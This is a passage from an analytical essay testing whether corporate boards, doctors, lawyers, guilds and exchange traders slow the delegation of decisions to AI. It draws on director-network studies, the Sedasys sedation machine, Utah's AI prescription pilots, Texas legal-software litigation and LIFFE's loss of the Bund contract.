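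Shi found a smaller effect with a simpler comparison, matching companies whose linked peer had just acted with similar companies that had no such tie. The linked companies were 0.13 percentage points more likely to start a dividend, compared with an average rate of 0.32% in that sample. For large dividend increases, the difference was 0.43 percentage points. Much of the copying came within two quarters of the first company's action, often with a second wave about a year after it, which fits the timing of annual board meetings.

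A shared director thus makes an uncommon decision somewhat more likely. Even the largest of these effects is far too small to make companies always choose alike, as the five firms in the earlier illustration did.

Shi also tested whether other connections between the companies could explain the results, but the estimates barely changed after accounting for supplier relationships, a shared large investor or a campaign by the same activist hedge fund. Companies that the same hedge fund had targeted became less alike on several measures, perhaps because activists make different demands of each company. If the tie had ended before the shared director passed 72, passing that age had almost no effect on copying, which suggests that the tie mattered rather than the director's age.

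Copying was stronger on boards with more outside directors. Shi attributes this to outsiders knowing less about the company and relying more on what they have seen elsewhere. For some actions, copying was also stronger when the shared director had served for at least four years. For several actions, it was weaker when the shared director sat on more than three boards. The company's profitability made little difference in most cases.

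None of the eight actions threatens a director's post, so the study cannot show whether ties help directors defend their posts. It does suggest that boards that lack information follow the example of other boards. Such a board might adopt or reject AI depending on whether one of its members had seen it succeed or fail at another company.

### How far the network has thinned

One director who sits on two boards can carry a practice from one company to the other, but a common refusal requires many companies to refuse together. People who sat on five or more boards were well placed to arrange that. Chu and Davis found that more than 90 people sat on five or more major American corporate boards in 1974, and at least 75 held five seats in 1994. By 2012 only one person, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute president Shirley Ann Jackson, sat on five S&P 500 boards.

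These counts depend on which companies are included. In a smaller group of 145 connected companies in 1974, nobody sat on six or more boards. Chu and Davis's figures for the S&P 1500, a broader index, allow a cleaner comparison. In 2000, 61 people sat on five or more of those boards, including the lawyer Vernon Jordan, who sat on nine. By 2010 the number had fallen to 11 people, none of whom sat on more than five.

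As a result, the average distance between two connected S&P 500 companies rose from 3.21 steps in 2000 to 4.23 in 2010, where each step is a shared director. The best-placed company in 2000 could reach 84% of the others within three steps, and the best-placed company in 2010 could reach 61%.

Chu and Davis attribute the change to a shift in how boards chose their members. In 1997 a director with three or more seats was 2.2 times as likely as a director with one seat to gain another within a year. By 2009 such a director was 0.66 times as likely. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, investors began to see people with many seats as too busy to do the job. Starting in 2004, Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, recommended withholding votes from anyone on more than six boards. Fewer than ten people were over that limit, but companies such as General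 Motors and Altria set their own limits. In a simulation in which boards kept their old preferences, the average distance between companies in 2010 was about the same as in 1996.

Chu and Davis then simulated the spread of the poison pill on the old and new networks, keeping the influence of each tie the same. Over five simulated years, 62% of companies adopted it on the 1982 network and 50% on the 2010 network. The adopters' ties differed more. Halfway through, two-thirds of the new adopters on the old network had ties to at least three companies that already had a pill, compared with a quarter on the new one. Few boards in 2010 would have heard the same advice from several connected companies.

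The evidence from political donations is similar. Val Burris had earlier found that executives on the same board gave more similar shares of their donations to the Republican Party. Chu and Davis built a simulation to match that pattern. On the 1997 network, the shares given by two executives on the same board differed by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 37 points for executives chosen at random. On the 2010 network, the average difference between board colleagues was 30 points. Both simulations assume that a tie has the same effect as it had decades earlier, so they show the effect of having fewer ties, but not whether each remaining tie has become stronger or weaker.

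### Other ways to coordinate

The sociologist Mizruchi sees the thinning of the network as part of a longer change that began in the 1970s. For three decades after the Second World War, American business leaders faced an active state and strong unions, while banks mediated disputes between industries. By the early 1980s, business leaders had weakened the state and the unions, and the banks' influence then declined too. According to Chu and Davis's summary of his later work, shareholders gained power over chief executives, who became less secure and focused on their own companies' share prices.

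On this account, business leaders lost the motive to act together as well as some of the means. A new common threat might unite them again. AI could be such a threat, but only if chief executives saw it as a danger to themselves. An insecure chief executive who needs a higher share price has a reason to adopt it quickly.

Mills and Domhoff (2023), in *The policy-planning capacity of the American corporate community*, dispute how much of this capacity business has lost. They compare corporations, policy-oriented nonprofit organisations and the inner circle in 1935–36 and 2010–11. They argue that business has developed its general policies through a planning process involving these groups since at least the mid-1930s, so the decline of banks as the centre of the network is irrelevant to business's ability to formulate policy proposals.

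This can be true even if Chu and Davis are right about the boards, because executives who no longer meet as fellow directors can still meet in a policy organisation. But the two sides disagree about how strong those other meeting places are, since Chu and Davis regard their results as consistent with research showing that other sources of elite unity have also declined.

The policy groups could help slow the delegation of control to AI by drafting and promoting a law that required a person to approve certain decisions. Such a law would bind newcomers as well as established companies. But a policy group cannot stop a member from replacing a department with software. Its members would also have to agree on the law, and some of them might sell AI or expect to gain from buying it.

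Counts of board seats also miss part of the elite. The number of companies listed on American stock exchanges fell by more than half between 1997 and 2012. Chu and Davis note that some newer companies give their founders enough votes to keep control. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Such a founder can adopt AI over the objections of every other director, or refuse it despite pressure from investors.

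### More people with two seats, fewer with five

Shi reports that the share of directors who sat on more than one board at a time rose from 10% to 15% between 1994 and 2023, which seems to contradict the decline of the inner circle. Over the same period, 79% of the companies in the data shared a director with another company at some point.

Both counts can be right because the number of ties a person creates grows faster than the number of seats they hold. A person on two boards links one pair of companies, a person on five links ten pairs, and a person on six links 15. In an invented group of 1,000 directors, 90 have two seats, ten have six, and the rest have one. The 10% with more than one seat create 90 + (10 × 15) = 240 ties. If the group later has 150 people with two seats and nobody with more, that share rises to 15% but the number of ties falls to 150.

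Chu and Davis found that the average number of other S&P 1500 companies to which a company in the index had ties fell from 7.14 in 2000 to 4.98 in 2010. Shi's study also includes many companies too small for the S&P 1500. Part of the rise in Shi's figure may come from better records, because the company that supplied the data on directors began collecting it in 1999 and filled in earlier years afterwards.

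A network of directors with two seats each can still pass a practice from one company to the next. Shi found that people with more than three seats transmitted less, which suggests that losing the inner circle may have reduced copying by less than the number of lost ties implies. Coordination probably suffered more, because a director on six boards could hear objections from all six and make the same case to each. Directors with two seats need a chain of conversations to get the same result, and one unpersuaded director can break it.

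### Competitors and the Clayton Act

Shared directors would be most useful for a joint refusal to delegate control to AI if they linked direct competitors, since a competitor that didn't refuse could take customers from one that did. American law has restricted such ties since 1914. Section 8 of the Clayton Act prohibits one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies if both are above a certain size. Congress wanted to stop rivals from coordinating their strategies or exchanging sensitive information. The law exempts companies that barely compete with each other. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice enforce it, usually by making the person give up one of the posts.

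Companies in the same line of business still share directors. In Shi's data, 34% of linked pairs belong to the same broad industry, and 11% have the same four-digit industry code, the narrowest category used. These ties may be legal, since two restaurant chains, for example, can share a code but operate in different parts of the country. Shi treats the pairs in the data as companies that do not compete directly. Even so, many of the linked companies face similar decisions about the same technology.

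Rivals can also meet indirectly. If the chief executives of two competing airlines both sit on a bank's board, Section 8 does not apply, because neither serves both airlines. They can hear each other's views on automation several times a year, and the bank might even prefer that neither airline start an expensive automation race. A shared refusal to delegate control to AI could begin there, though neither airline would gain a way to punish the other for breaking it.

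Section 8 therefore weakens the case for reading the research on shared directors as evidence of a brake, because most of the evidence comes from ties the law allows, between companies that pose little threat to one another. Shi also leaves out banks, insurers and utilities, as is common in financial research. Regulation and old relationships may make coordinated refusal easier in those industries than elsewhere, but Shi's estimates can't show whether they do.

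### From dividends to technology

Shared directors could matter more for the spread of technology than for the spread of dividends. A board can easily find out how other companies start a dividend, but a board considering AI needs to know whether the system worked, what it cost and who objected, and companies seldom publish all of that. A director who has seen another company adopt AI can answer in confidence. Shi cites research linking shared directors to innovation, including work by Felipe Cabezon and Gerard Hoberg (2025), and evidence that shared directors influence investment.

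The safest inference from the studies of pills and dividends is that ties between boards speed the spread of a practice once some connected boards have adopted it and approve of the result. It is much harder to tell from this research whether ties would slow delegation to AI, because records show when a board adopts a practice but not when a director quietly talks her colleagues out of one. Benton could study refusal only because shareholders had voted on a specific proposal, which left a record of what the board had declined to do.

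A count of adoptions can still detect a brake if linked companies adopt later than they otherwise would, but it measures only the net effect of directors' advice. If half the shared directors came back from other boards enthusiastic about AI and half came back alarmed, the average effect might be zero even though they had changed many decisions.

Comparing AI use at well-connected and poorly connected companies would not show whether shared directors affect adoption. Large, rich companies attract sought-after directors and can also afford expensive software. A board that has already decided to adopt AI may also recruit a director who has done it before, so the decision would have led to the tie. University friendships avoid this second problem because they formed long before the technology arrived. But graduates of leading universities may also run richer companies or know more about AI.

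In Shi's data, before correction for such problems, linked pairs copied each other no more than pairs whose tie had ended, and slightly less for several actions. But the method based on retirement ages gave positive effects. Shi attributes the difference to companies with similar strategies, which tend to act alike anyway and have less need of a shared director. A researcher who made the uncorrected comparison for AI could conclude that ties slow adoption when they actually speed it up.

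The same retirements could provide a better test of the brake hypothesis for AI. If the hypothesis is right, a company that shares a director with one that has rejected an AI system should be less likely to adopt that system, and this reluctance should fade when the director retires. The effect should also be stronger for systems that take over senior managers' decisions than for those that replace routine work. If shared directors slowed the adoption of both kinds equally, they might only be passing on sensible doubts about the software.

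Researchers often score a company's exposure to AI by how many of its employees' tasks the technology could perform. A high score does not mean that the company has adopted AI, let alone handed over control. A bank might use AI to answer most customer calls while its executives still decide whom to lend to, which businesses to buy and when to close a branch. If a study found that shared directors sped up the automation of the call centre, we would still know little about whether the same executives would give up those decisions.

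## Case histories: doctors and lawyers, whose work the law reserves

Unlike a director who talks her colleagues out of buying software, doctors and lawyers who oppose a technology usually leave a record, because they have to persuade a regulator, a court or a legislature. They also have the strongest legal protection of any group the brake hypothesis covers, since the law reserves much of their work for them. If they can't slow the delegation of control to AI systems, department heads probably can't either.

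The records show what happened more clearly than why. A doctor will write that a machine is unsafe whether she fears for her patients or her income, but the two motives lead to different behaviour. Someone worried about safety should object most to the riskiest uses and drop her objections once there is good evidence that the machine is safe. Someone protecting her position should object most to the uses that would take the most work from her, whatever the trials find, and should accept changes that leave her role intact.

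### Clinical judgement against a formula

Suppose a psychologist has a patient's test scores and history and must predict whether he will relapse within a year. She can weigh the facts in her head or put them into a formula fitted to data from earlier patients. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared the two methods. In all but one, the formula did at least roughly as well as the clinicians.

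Later research confirmed this. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, depending on the cutoff used. Experienced clinicians fared no better against the formulas than beginners, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material. Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, put the formulas' advantage at 13%.

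Most clinicians went on using their own judgement anyway. They could do this without a law or an organised campaign, because each clinician chose how to make predictions and few patients could go to a formula instead. In *Causes and Effects of My Disturbing Little Book* (1986), Meehl attributed the resistance to several causes, including fear of losing work to technology, ignorance of the research, clinicians' image of themselves and a feeling that formulas dehumanise patients. He did not measure how much each cause mattered, and he was describing people who had disagreed with him for 30 years.

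Self-interest and honest overconfidence both fit clinicians' reluctance to use formulas better than concern for patients does. Concern for patients should have led them to adopt formulas first where mistakes did the most harm, and to overrule them only in unusual cases, such as Meehl's example of a man who is predicted to go to the cinema but has just broken his leg. Overconfidence is plausible because a psychologist seldom hears what became of the people she misjudged. The case for switching was also weaker than the averages suggest. In about half the studies, formulas and clinicians did roughly equally well, so many clinics would have gained little for the trouble.

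The delay lasted at least half a century in psychology. It ended sooner in consumer lending, where the bank lost money on bad loans and could overrule the loan officers who made them. In general medicine, doctors made the formulas part of their own work. A family doctor may calculate a patient's risk of a heart attack with a standard score, but she still decides what to prescribe.

A Microsoft study from October 2026, which Microsoft AI describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, weakens the argument for clinical judgement that a formula needs a person to work out which facts matter and collect them. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference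 materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%, so the physicians were wrong more than two and a half times as often as the system.

Hospitals have not had time to act on this result, so we can learn little yet from the fact that doctors still make the diagnoses. But doubts about accuracy alone can no longer explain a long delay. A cautious doctor can reasonably ask for trials on real patients, because a wrong diagnosis or a needless test could harm them. If those trials also favour the system and doctors still refuse to let it diagnose, safety will explain their refusal no better than it explained the psychologists'.

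### Sedasys

Meehl's formulas took little paid work away from anyone, but Sedasys, a machine from the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery, could have taken a great deal from anaesthesia staff. It gave propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to patients having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut. In American practice, anaesthesia staff gave propofol, while nurses gave slower sedatives under a gastroenterologist's direction. Sedasys would have let a gastroenterologist's team use propofol without anaesthesia staff. According to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*, anaesthesia services took part in 16.7% of American outpatient colonoscopies in 2006 and 58.1% in 2015, at considerable expense and with minimal effect on the quality of the procedures.

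The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the machine worked. It tracked the patient's breathing, oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If the patient responded poorly, the machine limited any increase in the dose. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell too low, it cut off the propofol until a clinician restarted it.

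The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, gave the machine a fast-track review in 2008. Its outside advisers recommended approval in May 2009, although the American Society of Anesthesiologists had argued against it at the advisers' meeting. The society's objections included a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to manage a patient who lost consciousness (Becker's Hospital Review, *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*). The FDA then rejected the machine despite its advisers' recommendation (AORN, *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*). Europe and Canada approved it in May 2010.

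The FDA wanted more data with anaesthetists in the comparison group, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, and the company complained that nobody had asked for this before. The request was still reasonable. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* reports adverse events in 5.8% of trial patients sedated with Sedasys and 8.7% of those given the older sedatives. These figures suggest that the machine was safer than the older drugs, but they don't show whether it was as safe as an anaesthetist giving propofol.

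In December 2011 the FDA agreed to review its decision (FDAnews, *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review*, 2011). In May 2013, four years after the advisers' vote, it approved the machine for light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults in the two gut examinations. Sales began in October 2014. By mid-2015 four hospitals were using the machine, according to Gizmodo Australia. The company gave up on it in March 2016.

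Accounts differ on how much the anaesthetists contributed to the failure. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* lists a lack of demand as the root cause and puts the society's opposition first under that heading. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the machine. They say it could lighten sedation by itself but not deepen it, it was too slow for busy clinics, and many patients and doctors wanted deeper sedation than the approval allowed. Mahmoud and Mason work in anaesthesia departments, so one might expect them to prefer this explanation, but the FDA's description supports their point about speed. The first dose took three minutes, and the team had to wait another three between increases in the rate.

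There were other problems. In May 2015 the company began a recall because some disinfectants degraded the control unit's plastic, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. Johnson & Johnson was also restructuring its device business at the time.

Opposition probably explains more of the four-year delay than of the poor sales. Gastroenterologists could want the machine whatever anaesthetists thought of it, yet few hospitals bought it. The company also left the business although it had had approval in Europe and Canada since 2010, which suggests that the American society was not the main obstacle (though anaesthetists elsewhere may have objected too). Sedasys failed even after the regulator approved it, which counts against the claim in *Robotic Anesthesia*, a 2014 article, that only regulation held back fully automated anaesthesia. Still, the limit on depth of sedation, though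 a safeguard, gave hospitals a reason not to buy the machine. If the society's objections helped to produce that limit, they also hurt sales.

The evidence about the society's motive is mixed. Its objections were specific, and the FDA shared its wish for better data, as we would expect if the society was concerned about safety. But sedating healthy adults for a routine examination is among the least dangerous things anaesthetists do, and their share of that work had more than tripled, so it is also where we would expect them to fight out of self-interest.

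### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's doctors had less influence over a chatbot that began handling prescription renewals in January 2026. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for a named company for up to a year, with possible extensions, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. A company called Doctronic obtained such a suspension for its chatbot, which asks patients about side effects and other medicines, then either renews an existing prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs and may not start a new treatment or change a dose.

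The agreement reduces doctors' role in stages. In the first phase, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor checks each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check only a random sample.

Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members sent a letter asking the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce reminded the members that their role was advisory and said they should have drawn up such a letter in a public meeting.

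The law allowed only licensed professionals to prescribe, but the legislature had given officials the power to lift that restriction, and the professionals had no veto.

The doctors did get changes. The state set up a working group with the board that now discusses new proposals before approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, one of them for irregular heartbeats. The state also made the first phase harder to leave, by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total. In July, six months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal.

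The early results give some support to both sides. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and judged 31% of its refusals overly cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, doctors would have questioned about 65 renewals and 87 refusals, so excessive caution was the more common fault. The first reviewer therefore agreed with the system in about 85% of cases. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and 91% agreement would not be enough in the state's pilot with another company, Legion Health, where the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires 98% and then 99% before it loosens review.

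In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions, for acne creams and gels. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) gives the starting price as $4.99 a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes advance approval of prescriptions for the first 100 patients, daily review after prescriptions are issued for the next stage of 500, and then a weekly check of a sample. The state's own description is stricter at the start, with two doctors approving each prescription, but its last stage requires only a monthly audit of at least 10%.

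Every one of these prescriptions carries a licensed doctor's name, but in Nolla's last stage that doctor may never have seen nine out of ten of them. She keeps the formal authority and the liability, while real authority over most cases passes to the software and to whoever wrote its protocol. Doctors can keep some control by writing the protocol, but writing it takes far fewer doctors than seeing the patients does.

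Medical associations have objected to the later stages more than to AI itself. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune in January that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Utah board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe and effective. By October the American Medical Association had published a framework under which AI agents can earn clinical authority, according to *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026). This suggests that the association does not want to exclude AI permanently.

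Each side accuses the other of thinking about money. The board warned in its letter against letting financial motives override patient safety. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes medical AI, attributes the resistance to economic interests and concern about jobs. Doctors have reason to worry, since Doctronic's co-founder expects each doctor to manage thousands more patients than now.

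Most of what happened still fits concern for safety. Smith objected to specific drugs, such as blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed an ulcer since the last visit. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no medical incomes to protect, backed the board and warned that supervision could turn into rubber-stamping. The College of Physicians wants physician oversight to continue even after the independent evidence arrives, a demand that fits self-interest equally well. Smith's complaint that the state had told doctors "you don’t have a say in it" concerns authority more than income, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, incumbents resist loss of power the hardest.

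So far the opposition has lengthened the supervised phase by months at most. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's programme, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Federal law, which Utah cannot waive, may be the more serious threat to the pilots. The FDA might treat the software as a medical device that needs approval, but it has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach.

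### Parsons Technology

Lawyers in Texas had a veto in the 1990s, and lost it within months of using it. Only members of the State Bar may practise law there, and the statute counted preparing a will as practising law. A committee of six lawyers and three lay people enforced the rule, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. The committee sued Parsons Technology over Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that supplied wills and other legal forms with instructions. In January 1999 a federal judge ruled that selling the program was unauthorised practice, and he later banned its sale in Texas.

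The legislature took away the lawyers' veto. By April a House committee had voted six to none to exempt self-help books, websites and software from the definition of law practice. The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) lists witnesses for Parsons and another company in favour, and nobody against. A State Bar witness took neither side. The final law took effect immediately and required products to state "clearly and conspicuously" that they did not replace a lawyer's advice. On 29 June, 158 days after the ruling, the Fifth Circuit appeals court threw out the ban in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc* (1999).

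In terms of the four conditions, the committee had a veto, but the profession did not act together to defend it and customers could get around it. The bill's supporters pointed out that six other states had already protected such products and that Texans would order theirs from elsewhere.

The committee's defenders raised a fair concern about safety, since a client harmed by a bad lawyer can complain to the State Bar, while the buyer of a faulty program has no such remedy. But supporters of the bill said there had been no documented consumer complaints about self-help materials, and that the committee went after only the most successful publishers. If they were right, self-interest explains the choice of targets better than concern for safety does, because the most successful publishers took the most business from lawyers but did not obviously do the most harm.

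The longer history also suggests that lawyers were acting out of self-interest. Thomson Reuters describes how American lawyers used these rules against automobile clubs that offered members legal help, with a wave of lawsuits soon after the Great Depression began. Lawyers needed work more than they had during the boom, though their clients' need for protection had presumably changed little. The Parsons case does not fit this pattern, because the economy was thriving in 1999.

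### New openings in law

Software companies are also better connected than automobile clubs were. LPE Project's *Techno-utopian, Cyclical, Political* argues that investors like legal software partly because it gets around the licensing rules, and that if it spread, elites in technology and finance would displace the bar. The Federal Trade Commission sided with the software sellers, arguing that the bar competes unfairly when it holds them to some of the rules for lawyers. In this case one elite was selling the machines, whereas the brake hypothesis tends to place elites and machines on opposite sides.

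Judges, who are lawyers themselves, made some of the later changes that opened the legal market to non-lawyers. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court began letting companies with non-lawyer owners, and some non-lawyer providers, offer legal services under supervision. Arizona's Supreme Court has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021. An AI company can therefore own an Arizona firm and employ lawyers to take responsibility for its work.

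England went further in 2025, when its Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. As with the Utah prescriptions, the regulator kept a professional's name on the software's work. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces, and the client has to approve each step.

Texas has protected lawyers more from human competitors than it did from software. In November 2024 its Supreme Court paused a plan to let paralegals do limited legal work. Weeks earlier, four senior legislators had called the idea a "grave mistake" (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Lawmakers Warn Court on Paralegal Services ‘Grave Mistake’*, 2025). The legislators had a safety argument, because the plan concerned vulnerable clients' family lives and finances. But the state already allowed the same clients to use a program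 with no lawyer involved.

### Bills on chatbots and licensed advice

By 2025 state legislatures were deciding what chatbots could do in licensed professions. The laws that passed were mostly narrower than the New York bill on chatbot advice.

| State | Main provision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and protect users' data | Passed, 2025 |
| Nevada | Companies may not present AI as able to provide mental health care | Passed, 2025 |
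| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, with AI in a supporting role | Passed, 2025 |
| California | AI may not imply that it is a licensed health professional | Passed, 2025 |
| New York | Companies are liable for chatbots' "substantive" advice in licensed professions | Awaiting a full Senate vote in March 2026 |
| Iowa and Idaho | The state may license AI medical services | Introduced by July 2026 |

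Three of the four laws that passed deal with mental health, where people had begun to report serious harm from chatbots. A legislature concerned about safety would start there. If professional influence were the main force, lawyers should have done especially well, but none of the four laws protects legal advice. The Iowa and Idaho bills would open medicine to AI. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, whose founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir.

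California's medical association backed the state's law, but the law protects doctors' titles more than their work. A chatbot may still suggest what is causing a rash, provided it is not presented as a doctor. Illinois protects the work itself, with fines of up to $10,000 for offering therapy by AI. Even there, someone who cannot afford a therapist can describe a bad week to a general-purpose chatbot and ask what to do.

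## Case histories: guilds and exchange traders, whom rivals could bypass

Town guilds in early modern Europe could lose customers to outside competitors, much as therapists in Illinois can lose them to chatbots. A weavers' guild could forbid a new loom inside the town walls, but people could still buy cloth from a village outside the guild's control. Guild masters, like the traders who later owned the futures and stock exchanges, controlled an institution but not its competitors. Their history is therefore a test of competitive displacement, the claim that people who refuse to hand over decisions lose their place to those who hand them over.

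Campanella (2023) thinks craft guilds are a better comparison for resistance to AI than the Luddites. Unlike the Luddites, who wrecked other people's machines, guild masters could write the rules.

### Craft guilds

A craft guild was an association of masters in one trade, with the exclusive right to practise it in a town. Rulers enforced the monopoly and took a share of the profits, according to Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*. The bargain gave the masters influence over new machines as well as over newcomers. Among the examples that the economists Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, collected are these:

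- In 1397 Cologne forbade its tailors to use machines that pressed pinheads.
- In the fifteenth century the scribes of Paris delayed printing there by 20 years.
- In 1561 Nuremberg's council, under the influence of the metal turners, moved against a coppersmith who had improved the lathe.
- Danzig's council reportedly had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly drowned after 1579.

Most of these inventions let one person do the work of several. A fourteenth-century Catalan writer, whom Ogilvie quotes, worried that a shoemaker with new tools might make 70 shoes a day where others made 20, and so ruin 100 or 200 shoemakers. He was right if the number of shoes people buy is fixed.

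Guild masters invented some new techniques and adopted others, and some historians argue that a guild's monopoly let an inventor keep more of the gain. A master had little reason to oppose a technique that improved his cloth without increasing output. Ogilvie still judges that guilds reduced innovation overall, because the same industries tended to be more inventive where guilds were weak or absent. In Normandy in 1782, 85% of cotton manufacturing took place in small enclaves outside guild control. However, inventive people may have moved to such places, which would make guilds look more harmful than they were.

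From about 1500, English and Dutch industry moved into the countryside, where no single city could enforce its rules. Only a quarter of the English guilds that existed in 1500 survived to 1600. The machines of the industrial revolution appeared mainly in towns without guilds, such as Manchester and Birmingham. In the Rhineland, an entrepreneur whom a guild opposed could get a factory permit from a neighbouring state.

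Elsewhere the guilds persuaded governments to suppress rural competition. Most European states blocked imports of cheap ribbons made on a forbidden loom. Courts also punished customers, as in 1662, when one in Bohemia fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild. Many guilds lasted until France abolished its own in 1791 and then forced the countries it occupied to do the same. In Austria and Württemberg, guilds went on blocking inventions well into the nineteenth century. Competition displaced the masters only where rulers allowed it to, so the "no bypass" condition depended on politics as much as on trade.

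Desmet and Parente (2014), in *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, explain the rise and fall of guilds by the size of the market. Suppose a machine costs a firm 100, overcoming workers' resistance costs another 150, and each customer brings a profit of 1. With 80 customers, the firm would not buy the machine, so workers have no reason to organise. With 200, the profit would cover the machine but not the added cost of overcoming resistance, so workers form a guild and block it. With 300, the firm can afford both. Resistance should therefore be strongest in medium-sized markets and collapse as they grow.

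The theory fits the American iron-ore industry, where, according to VoxEU, competition from Brazil led unions to give up restrictive work practices and productivity rose sharply. It fits Paris less well. The city had half a million people in the seventeenth century, yet its number of guilds rose from 124 in 1700 to 133 in 1766. The king's officials enforced the masters' privileges, so the large population did not help newcomers.

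### The London futures floor

The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) opened in 1982. Its members traded by open outcry, shouting and making hand signals on the exchange floor. In 1988 it began trading the Bund future, which soon became its largest contract. A Bund future is an agreement to buy or sell ten-year German government bonds at a set price on a later date. In 1990 a group of German banks founded a rival in Frankfurt, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), where people traded the same contract on screens.

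*Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (Pirrong 2005) reconstructs what followed. Two news reports from the time, *Liffe cuts fees as battle with Frankfurt escalates* (Paterson 1998) and *Liffe still losing ground to rival* (Verity 1998), add the monthly figures for spring 1998.

| Date | LIFFE's share of Bund futures | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 76% | Most of Frankfurt's business comes from German banks |
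| January 1997 | About 65% | Traders in London have had access to Frankfurt's screens since March 1996 |
| December 1997 | 60% | Both exchanges have waived their fees since September |
| February 1998 | 39% | Frankfurt has capped its fees since January |
| March 1998 | About 30% | LIFFE announces a fee cut from 42p to 25p a contract |
| April 1998 | 19% | Frankfurt offers LIFFE's members free terminals for six months |
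| July 1998 | Under 5% | |
| October 1998 | Under 0.1% | |

In June, when one of the last big Bund contracts expired, The Independent reported that the London traders held a minute's silence.

Floor trading was not obviously worse than electronic trading. In January 1998, just as the collapse began, the Bank of England working paper *Electronic versus open outcry markets* (Breedon and Holland, 1998) found that trading costs were similar in the two places. Pirrong found that the gap between buying and selling prices was slightly narrower in London until May 1998. A member who defended the floor in 1997 could have been protecting his income, but he also had respectable evidence for his position.

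Frankfurt's electronic exchange was cheaper to run. By one estimate, the staff and equipment for a trade cost about three times as much on a floor as on an electronic exchange. In January 1998 Frankfurt also capped its fees, so a large customer that had paid 4,500 marks paid no fee on further trades. LIFFE waited three months to cut its own fees. Pirrong concludes that a difference of around 3% of total trading costs was enough to move the whole market.

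Such a small gap could matter so much because traders prefer a busy market, where they can place a large order without pushing the price against themselves. Each customer who left therefore made the floor a little worse for those who stayed. In October 1997 an order for 100 contracts cost about $4 a contract less in London, by Pirrong's estimate. By March 1998 an order for 200 cost $6 a contract less in Frankfurt for customers who had reached the cap. Pirrong thinks his method probably exaggerates such differences for large orders.

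Low costs alone would not have started this process. For seven years German banks had sent Frankfurt enough business to keep it competitive with London, and Pirrong treats that support as essential. A well-connected financial elite sustained the rival that drew trading away from the London floor. The brake hypothesis assumes that such people will use their connections to keep the new system out, but the German banks had no stake in protecting the London floor.

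### The members' veto

LIFFE's members owned the exchange. Each "A" share carried part ownership and the right to trade, so the people who voted on whether to replace the floor included those who worked on it. Many were "locals", freelance traders who dealt on their own account. The Independent's *Outlook* (1998) blamed this arrangement above all for LIFFE's long resistance to screens and called the locals "modern luddites". The CFO's *Insight* reported that LIFFE was planning to spend at least £200m on a new trading floor while its rivals were moving to screens.

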